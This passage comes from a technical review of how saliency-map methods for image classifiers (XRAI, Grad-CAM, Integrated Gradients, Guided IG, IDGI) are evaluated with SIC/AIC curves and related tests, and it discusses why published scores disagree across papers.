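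XRAI leads Grad-CAM by 0.001 and 0.003 on AIC and by 0.017 on SIC for Inception, but trails it by 0.011 on SIC for ResNet. Its average lead over the four columns is less than 0.003. The table has no error ranges, and without some estimate of the noise, a lead of 0.001 is too small to count as a difference. A reader can't tell whether a different sample of photographs would reverse the order. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied reliability measures from psychological testing to existing metrics for saliency maps and found that the metrics can be statistically unreliable and that rankings based on them can be untrustworthy.

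The gap between region methods and pixel methods is much larger. In every column, XRAI and Grad-CAM are both at least 0.086 ahead of the best version of IG. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap of that size on both networks.

### The edge detector and the random map

At high information levels, the random map's bokeh images look very close to the original photographs, but the classifier still does poorly on them. Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that the choice of pixels affects the prediction and that the classifier is not getting the answer from the blurred background. This seems right for XRAI and Grad-CAM, whose areas under the curve are well above the random map's on both networks.

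The lower half of the table is less reassuring. On ResNet, the random map beats gradient times input by 0.445 to 0.315 on SIC and by 0.473 to 0.392 on AIC. On Inception, gradient times input is ahead, but only by 0.020 and 0.008. The ResNet result has two possible explanations, and the area under the curve can't separate them. Gradient times input may be a poor method, which would fit its failure on the two-input functions. But a random tenth of the pixels is spread thinly across the whole scene, like the thumbnail in the earlier example. ResNet may recognise a scene more easily from such a sample than from a cluster of bright pixels, even if the bright pixels matter to its output.

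The random map's score also affects how to interpret the other areas. IG with a black reference has similar SIC areas on the two networks, 0.515 and 0.530, but it beats the random map by 0.070 on ResNet and by 0.252 on Inception.

An edge detector is a sensible second control because some attribution maps look very similar to its output. On AIC for ResNet it scores 0.552, ahead of both black-reference IG (0.527) and plain gradients (0.532), but it trails both in the other three columns. It ranks regions without using any information about the classifier, so at least in this column a higher area does not mean a more faithful map. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that edges do well when a single object fills most of the picture, because nearly all the edges then belong to it. In a photograph of two Norfolk terriers, the edge detector picked out more of the background than of the dogs.

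Both controls scatter their pixels, whereas XRAI and Grad-CAM mark connected areas. XRAI therefore differs from the random map both in which parts of the picture it restores and in whether they return in one piece. A fairer control would add XRAI's segments in random order. An even simpler one would restore a growing patch in the middle of every photograph.

Dabkowski and Gal had included a control of this kind in 2017. On their metric, where lower is better, the whole picture scored 1.366, a central box, the same for every photograph, scored 0.645, and their own method scored 0.318. The box closed more than two thirds of the gap between the whole picture and their method, and the classifier did slightly better on it than on the full photograph. A compact patch in a sensible place can evidently do well on ImageNet without any information about the network. The 2019 table has no such row,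 so it's unclear how close a central patch would have come to the 0.70 to 0.76 that XRAI and Grad-CAM scored.

### Agreement with people and with object outlines

Kapishnikov and colleagues checked their measure in two ways, one of which was to look at the maps. With the top 20 per cent of the two-terrier photograph restored, the IG maps looked grainy, while XRAI marked both dogs and the classifier gave the right answer. Grad-CAM tended to start from one spot and expand it, and with several objects it sometimes highlighted the space between them. On a Sussex spaniel it began with one eye, while XRAI marked both eyes and the snout. The researchers found that the order of the areas under the curves matched what they saw, and they describe the ranking as in line with general consensus.

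Such a match shows that SIC and AIC favour maps that people find plausible. It is weak evidence of faithfulness, because nobody knew beforehand which parts of the spaniel the network was using. If one eye was enough for the network's answer, Grad-CAM's narrower map would better describe what was sufficient.

The other check compared the maps with the outlines of the labelled objects. XRAI scored 0.836, Grad-CAM 0.742, and the three versions of IG between 0.709 and 0.729. This comparison left out plain gradients, gradient times input and both controls. As on the curves, the two region methods scored higher than IG.

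Beyond that, the two measures agree very little. The five methods form ten pairs, six of which compare a region method with a version of IG. The outline scores and all four columns of areas rank those six pairs the same way. The other four pairs are XRAI against Grad-CAM and the versions of IG against one another. Checking these against each of the four columns gives 16 comparisons, and the outline scores agree with the areas in 8, the number expected by chance. The 16 are not independent, and one pair is nearly tied on outlines. IG scores 0.710 with a black reference and 0.709 with four random ones, but the areas for these two versions differ by about 0.11 on ResNet. The outline scores of XRAI and Grad-CAM differ by 0.094, but their areas are almost equal. The outline test therefore supports the broad result that region methods outscore pixel methods, but provides little evidence about finer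 differences.

Even that support depends on the classifier having used the object rather than, say, the lawn around a terrier. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that a method that favours the foreground will do well on outline tests whatever the model does. XRAI has such a tendency built in because its segments follow edges in the photograph, which often include the borders of objects. Its regions can therefore fit a dog neatly even when the underlying scores are rough.

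In medical scans, useful evidence may sometimes lie outside the outline. *SVD-Fusion CAM* compares maps for two kinds of brain tumour that take up similar shares of the scan, 3.9 and 4.7 per cent. Its maps concentrated on meningiomas, which have sharp margins, at 4.2 times the chance level, but on gliomas at only 1.7 times. The paper suggests that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by changes in the surrounding tissue. If so, a low outline score would be correct, but the experiments do not establish what the classifier used.

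Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured both outline agreement and faithfulness. They trained one tumour classifier normally and another with an added term that rewarded Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when a scan was cropped or flipped. The brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour on 27 per cent of scans for the first classifier and 36 per cent for the second. Faithfulness did not improve consistently. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 for both. The study used one dataset and one training seed, and it compared two classifiers under a single attribution method, whereas the 2019 paper compared methods on the same classifier.

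*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested XRAI and seven other methods on two sets of chest X-rays. XRAI agreed best with the radiologists' annotations on both sets. It scored 0.519 for pneumonia, but averaging the annotation boxes from the other X-rays, without using a classifier, scored 0.465 and beat the other seven methods.

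The researchers then replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, until all of them were random. A map that depends on the model should change completely. A method passed if its maps before and after randomization were less alike than maps of two unrelated X-rays. Grad-CAM passed on both sets, and XRAI failed on both.

Kapishnikov and colleagues had expected XRAI to pass this kind of test because IG depends on the model, so a method built on IG must too. They showed IG maps from two digit classifiers. The map highlighted the digit when the classifier was trained on correct labels, and the background when it was trained on random labels. The X-ray result could partly reflect XRAI's use of segments. Two XRAI maps of the same X-ray look alike because they share segment borders whatever the weights are, while maps of unrelated X-rays share no borders. But a smaller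 study by the same group, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), also compared the order in which the maps ranked the pixels. XRAI changed little there too, under random weights and under retraining with flipped labels, while Grad-CAM changed a great deal. Both studies used X-rays, and XRAI may depend more on the model for ordinary photographs, but they show that the method with the best outline score can be among the least sensitive to what the classifier has learned.

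### A measure and a method designed together

XRAI takes its pixel scores from IG with black and white references, which has its own row in the table. Both methods use the same information about the classifier, and XRAI adds only the segments, which it computes from the photograph. Pooling the scores into segments raises the area by 0.174 and 0.149 on ResNet and by 0.119 and 0.093 on Inception.

One explanation is that pooling makes the ranking more faithful by removing noise from the single-pixel scores. Another is that connected regions score better on SIC and AIC even if the ranking is no more faithful. They keep shapes intact, which may help a classifier recognise them, and they compress well, which helps because the axis measures file size. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose that axis partly to avoid penalising connected regions, which XRAI produces. Both explanations may be partly true,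 and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Plotting the same bokeh images against the share of pixels restored would have shown how much of the gain comes from the axis.

In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2021) average gradients over small segments and report better accuracy than XRAI and Grad-CAM on a range of metrics. In the 2019 table, plain gradients score at least 0.18 below XRAI in every column. If pooled gradients can outperform XRAI, the quality of the pixel scores may matter less than the step that turns them into regions. The comparison is loose because *SWAG* also builds some of its segments from the gradients themselves, so the improvement may not come from pooling alone.

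There are good replies to these objections. The horizontal axis does not favour XRAI over its closest rival, Grad-CAM, which also marks connected regions and so suits the axis. XRAI also does not optimise the measure directly. It ranks segments by score per unit of area, whereas a method designed to do best on these curves would divide by compressed size. The axis also can't create a recovery that did not happen. When the classifier gives the right answer on a mostly blurred photograph, the restored region was enough, with help from the blurred surroundings. The two controls show that arbitrary pixels do much worse, but because the pixels in both are scattered, they can't show that arbitrary regions would.

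Their remaining defence is that cluttered maps are hard to read. They cite *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, in which Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) asked five ophthalmologists to compare displays of the same IG scores on photographs of the retina. On 51 images, the doctors preferred simple outlines of the important areas to a more cluttered display by about two to one, even though the outlines missed relevant features more often. This is evidence that simpler displays benefit readers, at least in what they prefer, but the study did not measure whether the outlines improved the doctors' diagnoses.

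The same paper gives little support for building tidiness into a test of faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a model may rely on a texture that looks like noise, in which case tidying the map misrepresents the model. They add that displays fitted too closely to what people expect can encourage confirmation bias by hiding cases where the model and the doctor reason differently. They advise making tidiness a separate setting, applied to the display after the attribution scores have been computed. SIC and AIC instead build tidiness into the test score through the file-size axis.

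## Guided Integrated Gradients and its retest on eleven classifiers

In the 2019 test, maps that score single pixels did much worse than maps of connected regions. XRAI made pixel maps less grainy by pooling their scores into segments. In 2021, Kapishnikov and colleagues tried to remove the graininess from the pixel scores themselves with Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG), which changes the path along which IG adds up its gradients. Guided IG beat IG on SIC in most of their comparisons. *IDGI* repeated the comparison on eleven networks in 2023 and found that the result depended on which measure was used for the horizontal axis.

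### How Guided IG picks its path

IG fades in every pixel at the same rate. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that this straight path passes through half-faded pictures in which the network has large gradients on pixels unrelated to the class. These gradients tend to be similar from one step to the next, so they add up instead of cancelling out and leave speckle in the background of the map.

Guided IG brings pixels in at different times. At each step it looks at the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the photograph, picks the 10 per cent with the smallest absolute gradients, and moves only those. Pixels to which the network hardly responds therefore go early, and sensitive ones wait. Let $g_i(\alpha)$ be the gradient for pixel $i$ at point $\alpha$ on the path, and $v_i(\alpha)$ the rate at which that pixel is changing there. The rule is a shortcut for finding the path that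 minimises

$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \lvert g_i(\alpha)\, v_i(\alpha) \rvert \, d\alpha$$

An exact solution would require knowing the network's output at every possible picture. The scores still add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, as they do for IG.

An invented score with two inputs shows the benefit. Let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 4x_1(1-x_1)x_2$, with the photograph at (1, 1) and the reference at (0, 0). The second input has no effect when $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so it makes no difference in either picture. It only matters in between. On IG's straight path, both inputs equal $\alpha$, and the second one receives

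$$\int_0^1 4\alpha(1-\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

That leaves only 1/3 for the first. Guided IG starts at (0, 0), where the gradients are 1 and 0. It moves $x_2$ to 1, which changes nothing, and then moves $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets the whole score of 1.

The rule can also go wrong when evidence is redundant, as in a picture of two terriers on a lawn. Let $F = \min(1,\, 2x_1 + x_2)$, so that either input alone is enough for the full score. IG gives 2/3 to the first input and 1/3 to the second. Guided IG moves the second input first because its gradient is smaller. This takes the score to 1, so the first input gets zero even though it has more influence. SIC would not penalise this result, because restoring the second input alone brings the answer back.

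Kapishnikov and colleagues also worried that a free path might stray too far from the straight one, into pictures very unlike the network's training data, so they added anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through. With very many anchors, the path is close to IG's.

### The scores from 2021

The researchers used ImageNet photographs with three networks, Open Images photographs with one, and 165 retinal scans with a classifier for diabetic retinopathy. They computed SIC for the two sets of photographs but not for the scans. Blur IG, one of the rival methods, integrates gradients while a heavily blurred copy of the photograph sharpens. These are the SIC areas, with black and white references wherever a method needs one:

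| Method | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | ImageNet, MobileNet | Open Images, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.371 | 0.405 | 0.300 | 0.537 |
| Gradients | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.368 | 0.595 |
| IG | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.402 | 0.694 |
| Blur IG | 0.501 | 0.560 | 0.411 | 0.659 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.516 | 0.550 | 0.423 | 0.634 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.453 | 0.734 |
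| Grad-CAM | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.691 | 0.662 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.671 | 0.843 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.692 | 0.866 |

With 40 anchors, Guided IG beats IG by 0.040 to 0.052 in every column. Without anchors, its lead on ImageNet shrinks to between 0.006 and 0.021, and on Open Images it trails IG by 0.060. Grouping into regions still matters far more than the path. XRAI adds at least 0.149 to IG's area in each column, while switching from IG to Guided IG inside XRAI adds at most 0.023. One result from 2019 does not hold on the new photographs from Open Images, where Grad-CAM scores below plain IG even though it marks connected regions.

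The other measure in the paper compares each map with regions that people marked. It treats the map as a classifier of pixels and computes the ordinary ROC area, where 0.5 is chance. Both measures are available for Inception with the same references:

| Method on Inception | Agreement with annotations | SIC area |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.667 | 0.499 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.706 | 0.551 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.714 | 0.546 |
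| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.738 | 0.516 |

Every version of Guided IG scores above IG in both columns, but the three versions rank in opposite orders. The free path agrees best with people and has the smallest SIC area of the three. On Open Images, the free path agrees with annotations better than IG does (0.625 against 0.572) but has a lower SIC area than IG. Grad-CAM's agreement there is 0.474, slightly worse than chance, but its SIC area is 0.662, well above the edge detector's. Either the ResNet often relied on things outside the annotated regions, or Grad-CAM's smooth patches raise its SIC area for some reason other than finding the evidence.

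The anchors have their largest effect on the retinal scans. With a black reference, the free path scores 0.619 against the annotations, below the edge detector's 0.643 and far below IG's 0.833. Adding 20 anchors raises the score to 0.863. The paper has no SIC areas for the scans, so it is unclear whether the free path would also score poorly on SIC.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran a test that needed no annotations or restored pixels. They built paths that start at a photograph, pass through random points and return to the same photograph. If a pixel's true score is defined as its average over all possible paths, that score is zero for these loops, because every loop has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 loops, the mean squared error of Guided IG was 19 per cent of IG's on MobileNet, 24 per cent on Inception and 28 per cent on ResNet. This supports the claim that Guided IG picks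 up less noise along the path, but it doesn't test whether the pixels it ranks first are enough to produce the network's answer.

### Squared gradients on eleven networks

*IDGI* proposes another cure for the same noise. The method, also called IDGI, keeps the path of IG, Guided IG or Blur IG and changes how each step's contribution gets divided among the pixels. Let $g_{ij}$ be the gradient for pixel $i$ at step $j$, and $d_j$ the change in the class score during that step. Then

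$$\mathrm{IDGI}_i = \sum_j \frac{g_{ij}^2}{\sum_k g_{kj}^2}\, d_j$$

IG multiplies each pixel's gradient by how far that pixel moved. IDGI leaves out the movement and divides the actual change in the classifier's score among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. If two pixels have gradients of 3 and −1 and the score rises by 0.10, they receive 0.09 and 0.01. Squaring favours the few pixels with large gradients. IDGI can also give a black pixel a value above zero when the reference is black.

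IDGI also discards the gradient's sign. If both pixels in the example grew brighter, IG would give the second one a negative score for the class, whereas IDGI would give it a small positive score. In a picture of a cat beside a dog, the dog's pixels could receive positive scores for "cat" at every step where the classifier's cat output rises.

In tests with the settings described earlier, IDGI raised the area under the curve in all 132 comparisons, which covered eleven networks, three paths, two curves and two versions of the horizontal axis. When the horizontal axis was based on file size, the average SIC area over the eleven networks rose from 0.070 to 0.230 for IG, from 0.056 to 0.189 for Guided IG, and from 0.112 to 0.167 for Blur IG.

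### From file size to MS-SSIM

The second version of the axis replaced compressed size with MS-SSIM, to reduce the noise in the thinly filled groups at the low end.

MS-SSIM compares two pictures window by window, at several resolutions. The main term for a window is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{xz} + C}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_z^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$ are the variances of brightness in the photograph and the bokeh image, $\sigma_{xz}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. The term is 1 when the windows match and near 0 when one of them is flat and the other is not. MS-SSIM averages over windows and combines the resolutions into a single number.

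The new axis therefore measures similarity to the original image, which is not quite the same as information. For example, replacing the lawn in a photo of a terrier with random noise would make the file larger but the image less similar to the original.

Scattered pixels also affect the two axes differently. Suppose the blurred copy of a textured photograph is almost flat. Restoring a random fraction $p$ of the pixels across the picture gives each window a covariance of $p\sigma_x^2$ and a bokeh variance of about the same size, so the term is roughly $2p/(1+p)$. For a tenth of the pixels, that is 0.18. Restoring a tenth of the picture as one block gives 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere, or 0.10 on average. At the finest resolution, scattered pixels therefore move the picture less than twice as far along the axis as a block does, but the difference can be much larger with file size.

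The change of axis rearranged the methods. Three of the eleven networks show the pattern:

| Network | Method | AIC, file size | AIC, MS-SSIM | SIC, file size | SIC, MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | IG | 0.203 | 0.264 | 0.087 | 0.211 |
| | Guided IG | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.061 | 0.215 |
| | Blur IG | 0.266 | 0.264 | 0.171 | 0.214 |
| ResNet50-V2 | IG | 0.162 | 0.225 | 0.077 | 0.196 |
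| | Guided IG | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.067 | 0.213 |
| | Blur IG | 0.189 | 0.209 | 0.099 | 0.177 |
| VGG16 | IG | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.046 | 0.163 |
| | Guided IG | 0.141 | 0.212 | 0.039 | 0.174 |
| | Blur IG | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 0.166 |

Blur IG scores higher than Guided IG on all eleven networks, for both AIC and SIC, when image information is measured by file size. Switching to MS-SSIM reverses all of these results, though some of Guided IG's leads are tiny, such as 0.001 for SIC on InceptionV3.

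The case for Guided IG rests on its comparison with IG, which also changes with the measure used for the axis. With file size, IG has the larger SIC area on ten of the eleven networks, the opposite of the 2021 ImageNet result. With MS-SSIM, Guided IG is ahead of IG on all eleven networks for both curves. The maps, the bokeh images and the classifier's answers are the same in both cases.

Another set of scores in the *IDGI* appendix, from maps all grouped into XRAI's segments before testing, suggests why. On these maps, Guided IG beats Blur IG on all eleven networks by both SIC and AIC when the axis is MS-SSIM. When the axis is file size, it wins on all eleven by SIC and ten by AIC. This near-complete agreement between the axes fits the idea that Guided IG's ungrouped pixels add a lot to file size but less to MS-SSIM. The agreement isn't proof, though, because grouping also changes the ranking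 of the pixels.

### Whether a smoother curve is a better one

With MS-SSIM, fewer groups depend on a handful of pictures, so the curve should change less if the researchers draw a new sample of photographs, although it could still be measuring the wrong thing.

The reversal is too consistent to be explained by noise. All eleven networks rank the two methods the same way on each axis, and the ranking flips between the axes. If each result were a coin toss, all eleven would match on a given axis about once in a thousand tries. The results are far from independent, since the networks were given largely the same photographs and several belong to the same family. Still, a difference this regular looks like a consequence of what each axis measures. Removing the noise at the low end would probably have left Blur IG ahead by file size.

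There were also ways to smooth the curve without changing its meaning. Wider groups at the low end would hold more pictures, as would groups drawn from a larger collection of photographs. Drawing a curve for each photograph and then averaging the curves would remove the dependence on group sizes. Ranking all the bokeh images by file size and using each image's rank as its information level would put the same number of images in every group, but that would not be evidence that the explanations with the highest areas had become more faithful.

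Choosing between the axes depends on what a good explanation should minimise. File size favours explanations that restore the classifier's answer with few bytes, and MS-SSIM favours those that restore it while the picture still looks unlike the original. The second criterion is reasonable, since it's no surprise that a classifier recognises a picture that already resembles the photograph. But MS-SSIM is meant to measure visual quality as people judge it, and a classifier may need details that barely change the score. Neither axis measures how much of the evidence this network uses has returned.

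Blur IG has another advantage, unrelated to grain. It explains the difference between a blurred copy and the photograph, and SIC and AIC also start from a blurred copy. In the *IDGI* tests, IG and Guided IG explain the difference between a black picture and the photograph. A method could therefore score well partly because its reference resembles the test's starting point.

### A reproduction in 2024

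Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, tried to reproduce the *IDGI* results on ten of the eleven networks. The published code covered the method but not the modified curves, so they wrote the evaluation themselves, following the description in the paper. Here are some of their areas by file size beside the originals:

| Network | Method | AIC, *IDGI* | AIC, Singhi and Kumari | SIC, *IDGI* | SIC, Singhi and Kumari |
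|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | IG | 0.203 | 0.195 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| | Guided IG | 0.189 | 0.128 | 0.061 | 0.008 |
| | Blur IG | 0.266 | 0.277 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| ResNet50-V2 | IG | 0.162 | 0.054 | 0.077 | 0.005 |
| | Guided IG | 0.162 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.005 |
| | Blur IG | 0.189 | 0.617 | 0.099 | 0.425 |

The retest used the same methods, networks with the same names, and nominally the same procedure, but only some of its results match the original ones. On InceptionV3, the AIC areas for IG and Blur IG match well, but the SIC areas are several times smaller than the original ones. On ResNet50-V2, Blur IG's AIC area is more than three times the original.

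The value 0.005 appears ten times among the SIC areas for the three ungrouped methods. It is probably the lowest score the test can give. With 100 groups, a curve that stays at zero until the last group and then jumps to 1 has an area of half of 0.01, or 0.005. A score this low means that the softmax score for the typical photograph doesn't recover until the picture is almost fully restored, and SIC can't distinguish between methods that all score 0.005. IG and Guided IG both do so on four networks where their AIC areas differ.

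The reproduction did not repeat the reversal between Blur IG and Guided IG. Blur IG scores better than Guided IG on both axes for every network, except for one tie at the minimum score. Guided IG also scores worse than IG on MS-SSIM for all ten networks, so MS-SSIM does not favour Guided IG under every implementation. In the same study, insertion scores computed with probability ratios favour Guided IG over IG on nine of the ten networks.

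Guided IG itself may be part of the problem. Singhi and Kumari noticed that its maps looked very different when computed on a GPU and on a CPU. They then compared maps of each photograph before and after JPEG compression, and Guided IG's maps changed the most of the three methods. A small numerical difference can change which pixels fall in the lowest 10 per cent at one step, and every later step depends on that selection.

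IDGI's gains held up better. It improved 59 of 60 areas under the curves by MS-SSIM, with a tie on the other, and 52 of 60 by file size. The eight failures were IG on ResNet152-V2 and Blur IG on MobileNetV2, ResNet50-V2 and ResNet101-V2, each on both curves. Singhi and Kumari note that all four networks have residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, and suggest that these may interact with IDGI.

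The number of steps along the path may be a simpler explanation for why IG scored lower with IDGI than without it on ResNet152-V2. IDGI relies on a straight-line approximation at each step, which is accurate only when the steps are short. On InceptionV3, going from 8 steps to 128 raised the SIC area of IG with IDGI by 0.473 and that of plain IG by 0.004. On ResNet152-V2, the AIC area of IG with IDGI was 0.217 at 32 steps, 0.254 at 64 and 0.345 at 128, compared with 0.352 for plain IG. The area with IDGI was still rising quickly when the experiment stopped, so it might well have overtaken plain IG with more steps.

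### From 0.480 to 0.029

The largest gap between papers concerns plain gradients, the simplest method of all. On an Inception network, their SIC area is 0.480 in the 2019 paper by Kapishnikov and colleagues and 0.029 in *IDGI*. Their procedures compare as follows:

| Choice | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Inception, with the original design cited | InceptionV3 |
| Blur | Not stated | Gaussian, radius 20 |
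| Stages per photograph | Not stated | 25 |
| Groups on the axis | Not stated | 100 |
| Photographs | ImageNet validation, filter not stated | ImageNet validation, correctly classified only |
| Information level | WebP file size relative to the original's | Compressed size relative to the original's |

The change of network is the only difference documented in both descriptions. Any of the other differences could contribute, as could choices specified in neither, such as whether the axis starts at the blurred copy and how dips in a curve are handled. Filtering out misclassified photographs is an unlikely cause because it should raise AIC, whereas the AIC score for plain gradients also fell.

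A comparison with XRAI narrows things down:

| Map on Inception | AIC, 2019 | AIC, 2023 | SIC, 2019 | SIC, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.543 | 0.127 | 0.480 | 0.029 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.727 | 0.477 | 0.720 | 0.450 |

XRAI's areas fell by about a third, while those for plain gradients fell by a factor of 4 on AIC and 17 on SIC. A shorter axis in 2023, or a network that needed more of the image to classify it, should have shrunk both methods' areas by similar factors. Something in the later procedure especially lowers the scores of explanations made of scattered pixels. When *IDGI* grouped the plain gradients into segments, their SIC area on the same network rose from 0.029 to 0.477, slightly above the 0.450 for grouped IG.

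The strength of the blur is a plausible cause. Sharp pixels blend into a lightly blurred picture, which is already half recognisable, but look like specks on an unrelated background when the blur is heavy. The median then makes the fall steeper on SIC than on AIC. Testing this would require running the 2019 maps with several blur radii and changing nothing else.

### The same name on other axes

Some papers use the name SIC for a different test. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) introduces a variant of IG that constructs its own reference. It starts from the photograph and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that the network's internal representation moves towards that of a picture from another class. The final adjusted picture is the reference, and the adjustments form the path. The scores therefore emphasise what separates the photograph's class from others.

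Their "SIC" plots the softmax score against a threshold on the attribution scores, restoring features as the threshold falls. Another version deletes features instead. If the threshold is a share of the pixels, these are essentially the insertion and deletion tests. If it is the attribution score itself, the sizes of the scores affect the area under the curve, unlike in the original SIC. Either way, methods are no longer penalized for the larger file size that scattered pixels produce. On ImageNet, IG² scores 0.656 when restoring, ahead of Guided IG at 0.545 and IG at 0.476. When deleting, where lower is better, Guided IG is slightly worse than IG, at 0.212 against 0.205.

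*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of microscope slides, plots its versions of AIC and SIC against the number of top-ranked patches restored. Even papers that use the same axis can report areas on different scales. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses AIC with MS-SSIM and lists an area of 0.657 for the IDGI method on one network, while the highest such area for any ungrouped map in *IDGI* is 0.362.

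Here are the SIC areas for plain gradients and IG on Inception networks in five papers. Rahman and colleagues used a version of IG that leaves out the factor $(x_i - x_i')$.

| Paper | Horizontal axis | Plain gradients | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2019 | File size | 0.480 | 0.530 |
| Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021 | File size | 0.431 | 0.499 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Entropy of the grey image | 0.337 | 0.409 |
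| *IDGI* | File size | 0.029 | 0.087 |
| *IDGI* | MS-SSIM | 0.179 | 0.211 |
| Zhuo and Ge | Attribution threshold | 0.467 | 0.476 |

Comparing scores across a row is safer than comparing them down a column, because each row holds the network, photographs and settings fixed. The 17-fold drop in the plain-gradient score between 2019 and 2023 does not mean that plain gradients became less faithful, and the 0.467 from Zhuo and Ge is not a return to the earlier level. IG scores higher than plain gradients in all six rows, despite the different axes. That is decent evidence that IG ranks pixels better on Inception networks, at least for restoring the answer. The result does not automatically extend to other networks, since IG with a black reference scored slightly lower than plain gradients on ResNet in 2019.

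Papers can therefore be compared only by the direction of a difference that each measured under its own fixed settings, and that direction carries more weight when several papers agree. Grouping pixels into XRAI's segments improves results for every method and network in *IDGI* on both axes, and in the 2019 and 2021 papers as well, but this doesn't show whether grouping makes a map more faithful or only easier to recognise once restored. Guided IG's advantage over IG is less consistent. It appears in most of the 2021 results, in *IDGI* by MS-SSIM but not by file size, and on neither axis in the reproduction. More recent insertion scores are mixed too. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which tests three networks on photographs of pets, Guided IG beats IG on InceptionV3 but not on ResNet18 or VGG16.

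Comparing areas under the curves across papers would require the same trained network, photographs, blur, grouping and code. PAIR publishes an implementation that could serve as a common standard. Researchers who change it would need to release their version and run at least one shared control, such as a random map, so that readers can see how much the changes shift the scores.

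## Can the shape of the restored area give the answer away?

Every bokeh image has a border between sharp and blurred areas that was not in the photograph, and this border follows the map. If a map for "goldfinch" marks a bird-shaped area, the classifier receives a bird-shaped patch, and it might return to its answer because of the patch's outline rather than the pixels inside. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the positions of the top-ranked pixels alone can be nearly enough to identify the class.

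### A network trained on masks alone

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, such as ships, horses and birds. A ResNet-18 network trained on the photographs was right 84.5 per cent of the time. The researchers explained its answers with eight attribution methods. Two were basic methods: IG, and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. The other six combined each of these with SmoothGrad or one of two related methods, all of which use many noisy copies of the photograph.

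They then turned every map into a binary mask, with 1 for the top-ranked pixels and 0 for the rest, and trained another ResNet-18 on the masks alone. With masks from IG combined with SmoothGrad, this network was right almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. That was only a few percentage points below the network trained on full photographs.

A mask can show more than an outline, because the highest-ranked half of the pixels in a detailed map can look like a black-and-white drawing of the scene. IG also multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference image, so the ranking can reflect some of the photograph's pattern of light and dark.

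The result is a concern for tests that use such masks, because they may credit the selected pixels with information that came from the mask's shape. It doesn't count against IG with SmoothGrad, since even a perfectly faithful map that traced every ship would let a network infer "ship" from the mask. CIFAR-10 also makes the class easy to infer from a mask, because it has few classes and their shapes are mostly distinctive. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and many of them would be hard to tell apart by outline alone.

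### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues express the problem with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $Y$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $Z$ the altered picture that the network receives. Then

$$\mathrm{MI}(Z;Y) = \mathrm{MI}(Y;Z \mid M) + \mathrm{MI}(Y;M) - \mathrm{MI}(Y;M \mid Z)$$

The left side is all the information the altered picture gives about the class, and it limits how accurate a network trained on such pictures can become. The test is meant to measure $\mathrm{MI}(Y;Z \mid M)$, the information the picture adds when the mask is already known. $\mathrm{MI}(Y;M)$ is the information the mask gives by itself. The subtracted term is the information the mask would still add when the picture is already known.

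Suppose there are two equally common classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right", and the map always marks the object's side. The mask then gives 1 bit of information, enough to identify the class. If the test deletes the marked half and paints it grey, the picture already shows which half is missing, so the mask adds nothing to it. The subtracted term is 0 and the total is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit. A network trained on these pictures can be right every time, even though the test deleted the object. If the fill hid the deletion perfectly and left no other clue to the class, seeing the mask as well as the picture would add 1 bit. The total would be $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$, and the network could only guess.

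The original retraining tests fill the missing pixels with the average colour, which is close to the grey half in this example. A small network with three convolutional layers learned to tell replaced pixels from original ones with almost no errors. When Rong and colleagues removed the 70 per cent of pixels that IG with SmoothGrad ranked highest and retrained, they still got 73.7 per cent accuracy. Among the four versions of IG, this one came last when the test removed the top pixels and first when the test kept them. A leak would produce this pattern because it keeps accuracy high in both tests, and high accuracy counts against a map when its top pixels are removed and for it when they are kept.

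### How ROAD hides the mask

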